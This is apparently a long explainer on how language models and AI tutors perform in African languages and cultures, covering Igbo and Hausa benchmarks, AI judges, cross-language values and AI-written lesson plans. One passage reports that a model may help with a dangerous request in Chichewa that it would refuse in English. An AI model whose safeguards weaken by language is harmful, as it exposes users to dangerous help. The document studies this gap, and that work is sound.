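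This is good news for developers of AI tutors, because they write the instruction. A developer in Enugu whose tool ran on Llama 3.3 could leave the system prompt in English and let pupils write in Igbo. The result also shows that one badly phrased line in a prompt can easily make a model seem ignorant of a culture.

Asking the open questions in Igbo instead of English mostly affected fluency. The quality of the language fell significantly for five of the eight models, while accuracy did not change significantly for six. Most models' accuracy was already close to zero in English, so it had little room to fall. The two smallest Llama models broke down almost completely. One 167-word answer was almost entirely a single word repeated.

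AfriqueQwen is the only one of the eight models trained specifically for African languages. In *AfriqueLLM*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of Qwen 3, a Chinese model, on about 26 billion tokens, mostly in 20 African languages. They had only 318 million tokens of Igbo text, so they repeated it until it reached about 1.07 billion, or roughly 4% of the total. Another 13 million tokens of Igbo were machine translations of English web pages and mathematics problems.

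On CAB-Igbo, this training added very little cultural knowledge. AfriqueQwen's accuracy score of 0.102 was the second highest, but it beat GPT-4o mini by only seven points out of a possible 354. It invented social labels and gave rituals the wrong meaning. Its multiple-choice score was also 25 points lower in Igbo than in English. Part of the reason may be that Yu and colleagues released their models without training them to follow instructions, so AfriqueQwen is poorly suited to questions that come with a list of rules. They also drew on web text, which may seldom give a family's reasons for burying a child without rites. Including the original Qwen 3 in the comparison would have shown how much difference the African text made.

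### Ten personas from two states

Uzor and colleagues tested whether a model would draw on more local knowledge if told to speak as a local person. They used ten personas: a teenage boy, a married woman, a married man, a widow and a professor from each of two states, Imo and Ebonyi. Imo's dialect is close to standard Igbo and well represented online, while Ebonyi's is not. The researchers told the model to answer from within Igbo life in the persona's state and to avoid general Nigerian or African answers.

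The effect of the personas depended on the model. Averaged over the ten personas, multiple-choice scores rose by 10.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 1.6 for GPT-4o mini, and fell by 2.9 for Llama 3.3 70B and by 5.5 for AfriqueQwen. Gemini, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3 8B Lite hardly changed. Llama 3.1 8B scored 59.8% with no persona, 67.8% as the widow, its worst persona, and 72.6% as the professor, its best. A description of a widow contains no facts about kola nuts, so the extra text probably just made the model answer more carefully.

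Scores for Imo and Ebonyi never differed by more than 0.6 points. Uzor and colleagues conclude that the models treat the names of states as empty labels. But even a model with detailed knowledge of Ebonyi would have scored about the same for both states, because the correct options were the same and the rules for writing questions excluded any with answers that varied by region.

The researchers did not try the personas on the open questions, where they might have more effect. A persona could change the tone or the examples in an explanation without changing which of four options the model picks.

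### AI judges

Human marking is slow, so developers often use another language model instead. Uzor and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to score the other seven models' answers on the same scales the linguist used, then compared its scores with the linguist's for 1,238 answers.

They measured agreement with weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Larger differences between scores lower it more. For language quality, kappa was 0.833, and the linguist and Gemini gave the same score 90.9% of the time. For accuracy, kappa was only 0.112. The linguist's average accuracy score was 0.054 out of 2, while Gemini's was 0.574.

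Exact agreement on accuracy was 59.8%, which is low given how many answers the linguist scored zero. The linguist's scores add up to only about 67 points, so at least 1,171 of the 1,238 answers got zero. A program that gave every answer zero would have agreed with the linguist about 95% of the time, with a kappa of 0.

Gemini was a weak choice of judge for this subject, since it could fully explain only 26.0% of the answers itself. Uzor and colleagues print the prompts they gave the models but not the judge's prompt, so readers can't tell whether it included the correct answers. Gemini was also more lenient with some models than others. It gave GPT-OSS 120B an average of 1.113 for accuracy, the highest of the seven, while the linguist gave it 0.074. A ministry that relied on Gemini's scores would have picked GPT-OSS 120B as clearly the best in cultural knowledge, but the linguist ranked it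 slightly behind AfriqueQwen.

There was also only one human marker, a linguist, and if the linguist was too strict, some of the gap is not Gemini's error. Uzor and colleagues plan to have two people mark 100 to 200 of the answers, which would help to show whether Gemini was too lenient or the linguist too strict.

A study with more human raters also found AI judges unreliable, though not always lenient. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people from five African communities to rate illustrated AI-written stories about living with diabetes from 0 to 100. Five newer models, including GPT-5.5, judged the same stories. Their scores correlated with the people's at 0.82 to 0.89 for Luo stories, from western Kenya, but at 0.26 to 0.40 for Xhosa stories, which is too weak to be statistically reliable. The judges overrated stories about the Xichangana-speaking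 community of Maputo by 35 to 45 points, while GPT-5.5 and one other judge underrated Kikuyu stories by 14 to 16 points.

The human raters did not always agree either. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Hausa raters reached 0.81 and Xichangana raters 0.33. The Xichangana raters all thought the stories were poor, scoring them 24.5 on average, and differed mainly over how poor. So two Igbo linguists might agree that most of GPT-4o mini's explanations are bad but disagree on individual scores.

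The error went the other way in the evaluation of *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a tutor for African languages and cultures, where GPT-5.2 scored the tutor's answers lower than native speakers of ten languages did, especially for teaching and linguistic accuracy. The two sets of scores were closest on coherence and naturalness. Both this result and the Igbo one show that a language model can judge whether text reads well more reliably than whether it is right about a culture. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) advises researchers to treat linguistic and cultural competence as separate for this reason. A school could reasonably let a model check a tutor's Igbo grammar, but should have local people mark a sample of its explanations.

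### Invented customs and imported ones

The linguist also labelled what was wrong with each answer. When the question was in English, the main label was hallucination, or invented content, which applied to 93% of the 472 answers. Another 4% were correct. All other faults combined, including the Western default, accounted for the remaining 3% or so, about 14 answers.

When asked about Igbo customs, the models made up ones that do not exist. Replacing Igbo customs with American ones, as many critics of AI tutors expect, was rarely their main error.

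An answer could have several labels, and its main label was the first one the linguist assigned. Among all the labels on English answers, Western default was the third most common, after hallucination and shallow description, so some invented customs must also have had a Western slant. Western default was the main fault in at most about 3% of the answers, but a larger share probably had some Western slant. The labels also come from the same linguist who scored the answers and rated almost none of them half right.

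Still, faults in a tutor's knowledge and in its value judgements need different remedies. A tutor that invents a meaning for the five-part kola nut lacks a fact, which its builder could supply by giving it a reference text by Igbo authors to consult. That text would do little to change the tutor's value judgements. CAB-Igbo does not test those judgements, although its full name is the Cultural Alignment Benchmark for Igbo.

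About a third of the wrong options are labelled as Western defaults, so a model that chose these in, say, 60% of its mistakes would show a clear Western lean. Uzor and colleagues do not report this share. In English it would mean little, because GPT-4o mini answers 98.2% of the 296 questions correctly and makes only about five mistakes. Harder wrong options would produce more mistakes to classify.

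Ochieng and colleagues also distinguish invented details from other faults. One story described *umxhentso*, a traditional Xhosa dance, as something to eat. "This is very AI", a Xhosa participant commented. Other mistakes came from another African culture rather than the West. Kikuyu, Luo and Xhosa participants each found *sadza*, a Zimbabwean food, in stories about their own community. Some stories contained no errors but had so little local detail that, as one Xhosa participant put it, anybody from any culture could have told them. A reference text could correct the errors about *umxhentso* and *sadza*, but it would not necessarily make the bland stories more specific, because the model might not use it.

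### Newer models

GPT-4o mini dates from 2024 and Gemini 2.0 Flash from around the start of 2025, so the scores on CAB-Igbo describe models well behind those a tutor could use in late 2026. Newer models probably know more, but they still do better when given options to choose from. *CulturalMenuBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about food, found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 96.2% on multiple choice but 72.5% when it had to say whether a photograph of a dish matched a description, where guessing would score about 50%. GPT-5.5 did best of the models on these yes-or-no questions, with 81.4%, against about 87% for people. Answering yes or no is far easier than giving an explanation, so this gap can't be compared directly with the one for Igbo.

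There is very little evidence on how recent models perform in Igbo itself. In *IlùBench v0.1*, Chukwu (2026) asked Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 in July to explain one proverb, "Gidi gidi bụ ugwu eze". Chukwu's company builds Igbo training data, so it has an interest in finding a gap. When asked in English, the models translated the proverb and compared it with English sayings such as "unity is strength". When asked in Igbo, they explained it through other Igbo proverbs and ended by urging the reader to act on it. This resembles Gemini's better results in Igbo on CAB-Igbo, but Chukwu compared the style of the answers, and no native speakers had yet judged their accuracy.

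The models also gave different meanings for the proverb. Two explained *gidi gidi* as a crowd, which makes the proverb about unity, as in Chukwu's translation. The third confidently explained it, in both languages, as strength or a majestic bearing. This may be a legitimate second reading or a mistake, but a pupil who asked only that model would have no reason to suspect there was another answer.

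## What changes when the learner writes in an African language

A pupil in Kano, in northern Nigeria, wants to say the school food doesn't taste good. In careful Hausa she would write "abincin ba shi da daɗi". Like many people online, she joins two words and types "abincin bashi da daɗi", which literally means that food bought on credit is delicious. A Hausa speaker would still understand her, but a tutor that took the sentence literally might warn her about debt. Someone who saw only that reply might think the model had been trained to disapprove of borrowing, when it had misread her sentence.

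When a learner switches from English to Hausa, a tutor's answers can change because the model interprets questions less accurately, draws on different facts, or expresses different values. Developers need to know which of these has happened. Better Hausa training data could fix the misinterpretations, for example, but would not necessarily change the tutor's advice about family.

### How to tell the effects apart

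A tester can check for poor understanding by asking the model questions in Hausa that it already answers correctly in English. If its accuracy falls in algebra, geography and economics alike, the language is the likely cause. The tester can also have the model translate the pupil's message into English before answering, which would expose the mistake about the food.

A model can understand a question in both languages and still answer it differently because it recalls different facts in each. For example, Gemini answered questions about Igbo culture better in Igbo than in English. Poor command of Igbo would have made its Igbo answers worse than its English ones.

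A change of values is the hardest to establish, because there is no correct answer to check against. Take the earlier invented example of the obedient child, where local people averaged 3.0 on a four-point scale and the model averaged 2.0. Suppose that the model understands only 60% of the questions in Hausa and picks an option at random for the rest, which gives an average of 2.5 on those. Its overall average becomes

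0.6 × 2.0 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 2.2

The model now seems to have moved a fifth of the way towards local opinion, but its values are unchanged and it is only guessing more often. Researchers can detect this with questions on which local people hold stronger views than the model. If the model averages 3.0 in English and local people average 3.6, guessing would lower the model's Hausa average towards 2.5, while a real move towards local values would raise it. Researchers also need to reword the questions within each language, because wording alone can change a model's answer.

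### From IrokoBench to the models of 2026

The usual starting point for measuring understanding is *IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests in 17 African languages built with professional translators. One part has 500 multiple-choice questions on elementary mathematics, geography, microeconomics, international law and general facts. Another has 250 mathematics word problems without answer options, and a third requires judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Because the questions are the same in every language, a lower score in Yoruba than in English can't come from harder content, though it can come from an awkward translation.

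GPT-4o had the highest average score of the 16 models that Adelani and colleagues prompted. On 100 microeconomics questions, it scored 98% in English but 51% in Yoruba, so at least 47 of the 49 questions it got wrong in Yoruba were ones it got right in English. Most of its errors in Yoruba were therefore due to the language rather than the economics. In elementary mathematics the gap was 8 points, 88% against 80%, perhaps because numbers and symbols convey more of the question.

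A newer test, *AfrIFact* (2026), has models check claims about health and other subjects. It gives two scores for each language, so the table shows a range where they differ after rounding. The last column, from *The African Language Tax* (2026), shows how many tokens GPT-4o's tokenizer splits a text into, compared with the same text in English.

| Language | GPT-4o, multiple choice | GPT-4o, maths word problems | GPT-5.2, health claims | Tokens relative to English |
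|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87.4 | 84.0 | 83–84 | 1.0 |
| Swahili | 77.4 | 78.8 | 80–83 | 1.5 |
| Hausa | 67.2 | 64.8 | 78 | 1.4 |
| isiZulu | 68.2 | 57.2 | 76–77 | 2.3 |
| Yoruba | 61.2 | 62.0 | 77–79 | 1.9 |
| Amharic | 59.8 | 57.6 | 79–81 | 7.4 |

GPT-5.2 loses at most about 8 points outside English, while GPT-4o lost up to 28. This shows that a large gap is no longer inevitable, but the tasks differ, so the comparison doesn't measure progress. GPT-4o's multiple-choice scores also come from the best of five prompts. Its average score for the African languages across all five was 54.8%, compared with 60.0% for the best prompt.

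*Multilingual support*, a page for software developers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reports current models' scores on Global MMLU, a translated exam. Each score is given as a percentage of the same model's score in English. The largest model listed, Claude Fable 5.2, reaches 99.2% of its English score in Swahili and 98.5% in Yoruba. The smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, reaches 94.0% and 87.0%. An earlier edition of the page, which used a different translation of the exam, gave 89.5% and 78.9% for Claude Opus 4.

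The choice of model therefore matters more than it might seem from English scores. If Haiku 5.5 made 10 mistakes in every 100 answers in English, it would make about 22 in Yoruba. If Fable 5.2 made 5 in English, it would make only between 6 and 7 in Yoruba. All these scores come from the setting that lets the model think longest before it answers, which a tutor on a tight budget may not use.

The page has no figures for Hausa or Amharic, which are among the exam's 42 languages, or for isiZulu, which is not. An average across the languages would not show how well a model does in any one of them. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% across the 42 languages, but the average would be the same if the model had scored 95% in 41 of them and 53% in the other.

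Local companies often build tutors on models that anyone can download, and these models' scores often drop more than other models' when the language changes from English to an African one. In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) compared models on seven tasks in 14 African languages. GPT-4.1 averaged 81.0 in English and 67.0 in the African languages, while the downloadable Gemma 3 27B fell from 79.5 to 52.6. The researchers suggest that a shortage of training text is part of the reason. African languages make up less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2, a large collection of non-English web text, compared with 13.3% for Russian.

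Some of these results reflect problems with the test. In the same comparison, Llama 4 scored 11.2% in English on four-option knowledge questions, where guessing would score about 25%. The model probably gave many answers in a format the marking software did not accept. Its 15.8% for the African languages is therefore poor evidence of how well it understands them.

*How Well Do Large Language Models Understand Your Home Language?* (Shikwambane, 2026) describes AfroBench, a broader successor to IrokoBench that covers 64 languages and 15 tasks. Its results are also uneven, with higher scores in languages that have more data. The 64 languages are a small part of the more than 2,000 spoken in Africa.

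### What translation and tokens explain

A builder might avoid the problem by translating the pupil's question into English before passing it to the model. Adelani and colleagues tried this with a separate translation program. On the multiple-choice questions, the average score for African languages rose from 39.9% to 48.8% for Gemma 2 27B but fell from 60.0% to 54.1% for GPT-4o. Translation evidently let Gemma use knowledge that it could not use in African languages, whereas GPT-4o already handled the original questions well enough that the translator's mistakes did more harm than good. Current models are stronger still, so a builder should not assume that translating into English will help.

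Translating English questions into Hausa may also introduce errors. *Why Large Language Models Fail for Hausa Educational Content* found that models continued to fail on translated exam questions, particularly where the translation omitted or distorted something. It also examined errors in transcribed speech. A pupil who speaks to a tutor could encounter both transcription and translation errors before the model tries to answer the biology question.

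Token counts don't reliably predict accuracy. Wolof needs about 1.5 times as many tokens as English and isiZulu about 2.3 times, yet GPT-4o scored 37.8% on the multiple-choice questions in Wolof and 68.2% in isiZulu. Token counts matter more for cost and answer length. An explanation that takes 400 tokens in English would take about 2,900 in Amharic with GPT-4o but only about 1,000 with Gemma 4. Builders usually pay by the token and often limit the length of answers, so a limit chosen for English could cut off an Amharic explanation.

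### Does ChatGPT recognise only 20% of Hausa sentences?

The often-repeated claim that ChatGPT recognises only 20% of Hausa sentences can't be true of ChatGPT in general, because the name has covered many different models since 2022. It is also unclear whether "recognise" means identifying the language as Hausa or understanding the sentence.

If the 20% figure refers to understanding, the 2024 results already contradict it for GPT-4o. A model that understood 20% of the multiple-choice questions, answered all of those correctly and guessed among four options on the rest would score 20 + 0.25 × 80 = 40%. GPT-4o scored 67.2% in Hausa. It also solved 64.8% of the word problems, which had no answer options to guess from.

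The claim that models fail to recognise four sentences in five is more believable for the older GPT-3.5, which solved only 10.6% of the word problems on average across the African languages. If recognising a sentence means naming its language, the best of three models in figures collected by Azime and colleagues did so correctly 80.0% of the time, averaged over African languages. The claim is therefore out of date for current models. GPT-5.2 scored 78 on health claims in Hausa and 83 to 84 in English, so a Hausa-speaking pupil still gets a slightly worse service, but a far better one than the claim suggests.

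### Different facts, and the same exam in other words

Everyday facts test a model's recall better than translated exams do, because the right answer can differ from place to place. *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) collects answers from people in 16 countries and regions to questions about food, family, school, sport, holidays and work. It includes northern Nigeria, with questions in Hausa, and Ethiopia, with questions in Amharic. On short-answer questions, GPT-4's highest and lowest scores by culture were 57 percentage points apart.

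Models generally did better in the local language for cultures whose languages have plenty of digital text, but better in English for those with low-resource languages such as Hausa and Amharic. A pupil in Kano could therefore have got a better answer about northern Nigerian food by asking in English, which many people there do not speak at home. The models had stored some of the facts but could not reliably retrieve them when asked in Hausa. Gemini's better explanations in Igbo suggest that this pattern does not hold for every model and subject.

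BLEnD also has a flaw: it uses similar questions everywhere, including some about Thanksgiving and Halloween that make little sense in northern Nigeria. A good tutor would tell the pupil that people there don't usually celebrate Thanksgiving, but if the answer is supposed to be the name of a dish, the test has no obvious way to credit that reply. Using only local questions would avoid this but would make scores from different countries harder to compare.

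Global MMLU has a more basic limitation as a test of local knowledge. Students in the United States collected the original MMLU questions from free online sources, and the subjects include professional law. Even a perfect Yoruba translation of a question about the powers of the US Senate still tests knowledge of American government. Global MMLU reports that 28% of the questions required culturally sensitive knowledge, and that 84.9% of those requiring geographic knowledge concerned North America or Europe.

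Adelani and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by choosing five subjects that they considered culturally unbiased. They also wanted subjects that were easier to translate, because African schools and universities teach many technical subjects only in English or French. But the questions still came from the American exam and were not written for an African syllabus.

The 98.5% for Yoruba therefore means that Claude Fable 5.2 does almost as well on this exam in Yoruba as in English, which is strong evidence that it understands the language. But a model could get every question right without knowing how a Yoruba family names a child.

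A tutor that works well in an African language could even spread a foreign outlook further, because it removes the language barrier that pupils faced in the Kenyan textbook trial. If it describes a healthy breakfast as cereal and cold milk in excellent Hausa, children who would not have understood the advice in English will understand it, and the familiar language may make it sound local.

### Egyptian opinions in Arabic and English

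The best-known study of language and values in an African country concerns Egypt. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) built personas from the characteristics of real survey respondents from Egypt and the United States. It then put the survey questions to several models in both Arabic and English, using these personas, and compared the models' answers with the respondents' own.

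The models generally matched Egyptian respondents better when the prompt was in Arabic. The Egyptian persona was the same in both languages, so the description of the person can't explain the improvement. The match was worse for personas from underrepresented groups and on sensitive subjects such as social values, where a pupil might most want advice.

This is only moderate evidence about today's tutors, because the models included GPT-3.5, now several generations old, and they all answered as particular people rather than as teachers. People also write Arabic in many countries, so answers in Arabic could become more Egyptian or move towards a general picture of Arabic speakers. Comparing the same answers with surveys from Morocco and Jordan would help show which.

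### Value judgements in newer models

Labat and colleagues (2026) ask whether a multilingual model expresses the same opinions in every language, like one polyglot, or different opinions in each, like a crowd of people who each speak only one. The first kind of model would treat a Hausa-speaking pupil and an English-speaking pupil alike, but its advice could be foreign to both. The second kind might suit each community better, but it could give two classmates opposite advice because one of them typed in English.

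Newer evidence falls between these findings. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 on personal dilemmas. Claude's answers became more collectivist when the prompt was in the user's native language, while Gemini's became more individualist. GPT-5.4 responded to the country the user named, regardless of language. If a builder switched a tutor from Claude to Gemini during the school year, writing in a native language could then have the opposite effect on the tutor's answers.

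The answers also varied by topic, leaning most strongly towards individualism on gender and marriage but the other way on authority at work. A single score for "Western values" would hide this difference. A pupil in Lusaka might be encouraged to put her own goals first when she writes about marriage, and to obey her boss when she writes about work.

Even when the language changes a model's answers, it may not bring them close to what speakers of that language think. The online magazine The Argument found in 2026 that models tend to express liberal, secular values even in languages whose typical speakers don't share them. For example, models often refused to respond to the statement that people who dress or act as the opposite sex should be treated like anyone else. When they did respond, they typically agreed strongly, while 12% of people in the World Values Survey strongly agreed.

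This agrees with a larger comparison, *LLMs and Cultural Values*, in which Rigouts Terryn and Bulté put 63 survey questions to ten models in 11 languages. Naming a country in the prompt brought the models' answers closer to those of its people than asking in its language did. With either method, the models still leaned towards the values of a few countries, including the Netherlands and Germany. A builder who wants a tutor to take account of life in Ethiopia should therefore tell the model about Ethiopia rather than rely on Amharic alone.

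Language can also affect the tone of feedback. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, examined 309,815 conversations in the 20 most used languages on its Claude site. It controlled for the task, the topic and the values users expressed. Claude emphasised warmth more in Arabic and Hindi, for example by affirming the user's work, and rigour more in English and Russian, for example by correcting details and asking for evidence.

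A pupil in Cairo who asks Claude about the same essay in Arabic and English might get more praise in the Arabic reply and more corrections in the English one. The study's four scales account for only 15% of the variation in Claude's expressed values. Claude also labelled the conversations, and it might have counted some ordinary polite phrases in Arabic as signs of warmth. Anthropic does not yet know what causes the differences or how many of them are desirable.

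### When a model fails to see the harm

Some apparent differences in values may begin when a model fails to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, tested this in 16 languages, including Swahili and Chichewa, which is spoken mainly in Malawi and its neighbours. They gave older models pairs of texts, such as requests for tutorials on making breakfast and on making a bomb.

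Inside a model, each text becomes a long list of numbers. Xu and colleagues subtracted the numbers for the harmful text from those for the harmless one and averaged the differences over N pairs:

v = (1/N) × Σ (r₊ − r₋)

Here r₊ is the model's numbers for the harmless text, and r₋ is its numbers for the harmful text. The result, v, is a direction inside the model from harmful to harmless. If the same difference for a new pair of texts points the same way as v, the model's numbers separate the pair correctly, which guessing would do half the time.

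The smallest model succeeded 65% of the time in Chichewa, averaged over seven concepts including harm, fairness and truthfulness. Chichewa made up 0.00007% of its training text. A larger model from the same family succeeded more than 81% of the time in 10 of the 12 languages it had been trained on. The directions for one concept also differed between languages with a lot of training text and those with little. Google Translate produced the non-English texts, so poor translations may explain some of the weakness.

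A model with this weakness might help with a dangerous request in Chichewa that it would refuse in English. This would look to a teacher like a looser moral standard, but the model may be detecting the danger only weakly, in which case telling it to respect Malawian values would not help.

Tests of moral judgement can mix up the causes in the same way. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, had 17 models decide whether answers on public issues were appropriate, using 4,750 question-and-answer pairs in 14 languages. Accuracy differed considerably between languages. A model could decide wrongly because it misread the text, lacked a local fact or applied a different standard from the people who labelled the answers, and the accuracy score alone cannot distinguish these causes.

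Most of the evidence on values in African languages concerns Arabic. Xu and colleagues include Swahili and Chichewa, but they use models from 2024 or earlier and test whether a model can tell right from wrong as the test defines them, not what advice it gives. Labat and colleagues based their questions on a European survey. Anthropic's article discusses Arabic but no sub-Saharan language. We can still only guess whether a current tutor's advice changes when the learner writes in Hausa, Yoruba, Amharic or isiZulu, and in which direction.

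*Are Generative Language Models Multicultural?* (2024) suggests a way to find out. In that study, 18 native Hausa speakers answered 37 questions about culture and emotions and judged ChatGPT's answers to the same questions. Researchers could repeat this with a current tutor in Hausa and in English, and have the model translate each question to check that it understood. Eighteen people can't represent all Hausa speakers, but they could spot replies that miss the point, which a survey average can't show.

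### A pupil who mixes languages

Many pupils mix languages. A pupil in Kano might type "Ban gane photosynthesis ba, please explain again", which begins in Hausa ("I didn't understand photosynthesis") and ends in English. Tests written entirely in one language do not show how a tutor will handle mixed messages.

The closest evidence is about people who change language between messages. Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova (2026), in *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring*, translated 182 conversations into German, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic. When a user switched back to English, GPT-5 replied in English more than 95% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.5 did so less than 8% of the time. The models were about as accurate either way. A simple instruction in the system prompt did little to change which language they replied in.

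When a pupil mixes Hausa and English in one message, the model has to choose which language to reply in. An English word such as "photosynthesis" may help it identify the topic even if its Hausa is weak. But if it treats the whole message as English, the pupil may get a second explanation in the same language as the one she didn't understand. If it replies only in Hausa, she may not learn the English terms her exam requires.

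A builder could instruct the tutor to explain in Hausa but keep the English scientific terms, and then check that it does so with real messages that mix the two languages. Stating in the system prompt that the pupil lives in Kano would also help, so that the examples she gets don't depend on which language the model picks. When she asks for advice about her family, the tutor should answer the same way whether she writes "aunt" or the Hausa word for it.

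## Lesson material that chatbots write for Ghana and South Africa

Asamoah (2025), in *Ghana Charts a Bold Path for Ethical AI in Education*, describes a young teacher near Takoradi, on Ghana's coast, who used an app to produce a full lesson plan for the new curriculum within minutes. She told her colleagues it would have taken her hours. A plan like hers affects pupils who have never used a chatbot, and it may contain facts, examples, teaching methods and a view of what people ought to do.

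Researchers have studied what models write by default and what they write with local instructions, but seldom for the same lesson. Without comparing both versions of a lesson, they can't tell how much the instructions changed it.

### Four seasons in Ghana

Nyaaba, Wright and Choi (2026), in *Generative AI and digital neocolonialism in global education*, tested ChatGPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 between March and May 2024. They typed short requests with no background and looked for signs of Western dominance in the answers. When they asked what seasons there are in a year, both models listed spring, summer, autumn and winter. West Africa mainly has rainy and dry seasons, and southern Ghana has two rainy periods a year. A tutor that taught the four seasons as true of every country would be giving a Western default.

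According to the paper's abstract, the researchers asked Gemini about the seasons in the United States and Ghana and got the same four for both. But in the body, the prompt is the general question "what seasons are there in a year?", and the researchers say they tried identical prompts in different places. If the prompt named Ghana, Gemini made a factual error. If the prompt was only the general question, the answer left out the tropics, and adding "Ghana" might have been enough to correct it.

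The researchers grouped their results into six dimensions of bias.

| Dimension | Main evidence from their own tests |
|---|---|
| Western curriculum ideologies | Four seasons for the whole world |
| Cultural imperialism | Images that made transport in the United States look far more advanced than in Balochistan, a province of Pakistan |
| Pedagogical control | An environmental science lesson that needed a computer or tablet for each pupil |
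| Language marginalisation | A poor response to a request for "God is good" in Gurune, a language of northern Ghana |
| Racial and ethnic underrepresentation | A "human robot" with white features |
| Access inequity | Subscriptions that cost over $20 a month |

The last row is about the price of the tools, not the content of their answers. None of the six examines a model's advice on moral questions. The environmental science plan is the most relevant to a school, because a teacher with 45 pupils and no tablets could not use it as written.

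Nyaaba and colleagues don't say how many prompts they used in total, and they give no scores. They interpreted the answers using theories of digital colonialism, so they were looking for the kind of pattern they found. They acknowledge that other prompts could give other results and that their own backgrounds influenced their reading. They still report a consistent Western orientation "across all contexts", but a handful of screenshots can't support so broad a claim.

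One wrong answer proves that a model can make a mistake, but it is weak evidence of how often the model does, since even a mistake that occurs in only 5% of answers can turn up on the first try. Researchers could repeat the seasons question to measure how common that error is, but they would learn nothing about lessons on soil or fractions. To support a general claim about lessons, they would need to test many topics, preferably chosen from a syllabus before they see any answers.

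### Twelve names and 112 answers

*Insidious by Design* (June 2026), a study by two academics in South Africa, used newer models and listed every prompt. Between September 2025 and February 2026, the researchers gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot, nearly always in the free versions. Two prompts asked for stories about a named person, one beginning with the person getting out of bed and the other about the person collecting a matric certificate. The researchers used 12 names that suggested different racial and gender groups, which produced 96 stories across the four chatbots. They also asked each chatbot four questions about development, such as how African countries can achieve it, and collected 16 answers.

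The researchers then examined the characters' circumstances, which characters had plans and which had feelings or family duties, and whose ideas appeared in the answers about development. Characters with Black African names tended to live in townships or on the edges of towns, worry about money and owe their progress to their family's sacrifices. Afrikaner characters had bursaries, timetables and careers. The answers described women's inner lives in detail, but it was the men who made plans.

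This matters for comprehension passages and word problems, because a story can be full of local detail and still contain a stereotype. In one story by Grok, a character hears a neighbour's old bakkie (the South African word for a pickup truck). A teacher who checked only for local detail would approve that story. A class that read 30 such stories might learn that people called Nompilo struggle and people called Schalk become engineers.

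The contrasts the researchers quote are less convincing than they first appear. In one ChatGPT story, Mthokozisi Sithole straightens his sheets and goes out with a notebook of business ideas, poems and goals. In another, Schalk plans to thank his teachers, check his university application and join the engineering society. The first story seems to have come from the prompt about getting out of bed and the second from the one about the certificate, which invites plans for any character. The three Afrikaner names are also all male, so differences between Schalk and Nompilo Tshuma could reflect gender as well as race. Comparing Schalk with Mthokozisi, using the same prompt and model, would be fairer.

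Five of the names are clearly Black African and three are Afrikaner, which makes 40 stories in the first group and 24 in the second. It would also help to know how many stories in each group take place in a township or include a definite plan, but the researchers don't report these counts. They call their findings suggestive, not definitive.

Their evidence on development is firmer because anyone can check whether an answer mentions an idea. None of the four answers about the "developed" and "underdeveloped" worlds included the historian Walter Rodney's argument that colonial extraction caused underdevelopment. One of the 16 answers mentioned the economist Dambisa Moyo, a critic of aid. The researchers suggest that African scholarship is too rare in the training text to appear in the answers. But they also say that models can write about African thinkers on request, so the problem is at least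 partly what models write by default rather than what they know. A pupil who had never heard of Rodney would not know to ask for his argument by name.

An accidental finding in the study shows how much ChatGPT's default depends on the information it has about its user. Given only the name Sioux McKenna, ChatGPT wrote about a woman in a New York flat overlooking Central Park. When McKenna, a South African researcher, logged in and used the same prompt, the character worked on students' theses in Makhanda and drank rooibos tea. A pupil with a new account or no account is more likely to get a story like the New York one.

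### What South African teachers change by hand

Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *How K-12 Teachers Adapt Generative AI to Local Classroom Demands*, interviewed 30 teachers who often use AI, ten each from South Africa, Taiwan and the United States. They sorted the teachers' accounts by how much work the AI's answer needed and whether it was usable in the end.

Seven of the ten South African teachers described ideas for activities that needed little editing. One science teacher's tool suggested that pupils push against a tree to show that a force does no work if nothing moves. Three teachers described test questions they had to revise heavily, often because the level or vocabulary was wrong. Two described having to heavily revise activities meant to draw on local culture. Seven described local languages or traditions that the tools could not handle, which Xiao and colleagues class as a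 problem that a teacher's effort cannot fix.

The teachers repaired weak answers in different ways. One pasted textbook passages into his prompt so that the questions would match what his class had read. An English teacher found the tools vague about culture. She kept their general suggestions but added her own material, such as an analogy linking Shakespeare to local ideas of marriage, so most of the local content in her lessons came from her.

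Xiao and colleagues recruited frequent users with an interest in or experience of the cultural side of AI, so seven out of ten is not an estimate for South African teachers in general. None of the six types of experience they identified concerns a model's moral judgements. The models may rarely have made any in these tasks, or the teachers may have corrected only what they noticed. A missing language is much easier to notice than an essay question based on the assumption that a child should put her own goals first. A pupil who is revising alone doesn't get teachers' corrections.

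### A planner that asks the teacher first

Matthew Nyaaba, who led the four-seasons audit, also worked with Xiaoming Zhai to build the Culturally Responsive Lesson Planner, a customised version of ChatGPT meant to reduce this editing. It asks the teacher for local details step by step, including the language of the area, so teachers don't need to know how to write prompts, though they still need to know the community. According to *Transforming Science Learning Materials in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the tool then drafts a plan with bilingual vocabulary and local teaching resources, and asks for changes before it finishes.

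*Human Experts' Evaluation of Generative AI for Contextualizing STEAM Education* (Nyaaba, Nabang and colleagues, 2025) tested the planner with four Ghanaian specialists in science, computing, arts and mathematics education. Each chose an official lesson plan from Ghana's National Council for Curriculum and Assessment. They then prompted the planner to produce a lesson on the same topic, scored the result on 25 items and wrote a comparison of the two plans.

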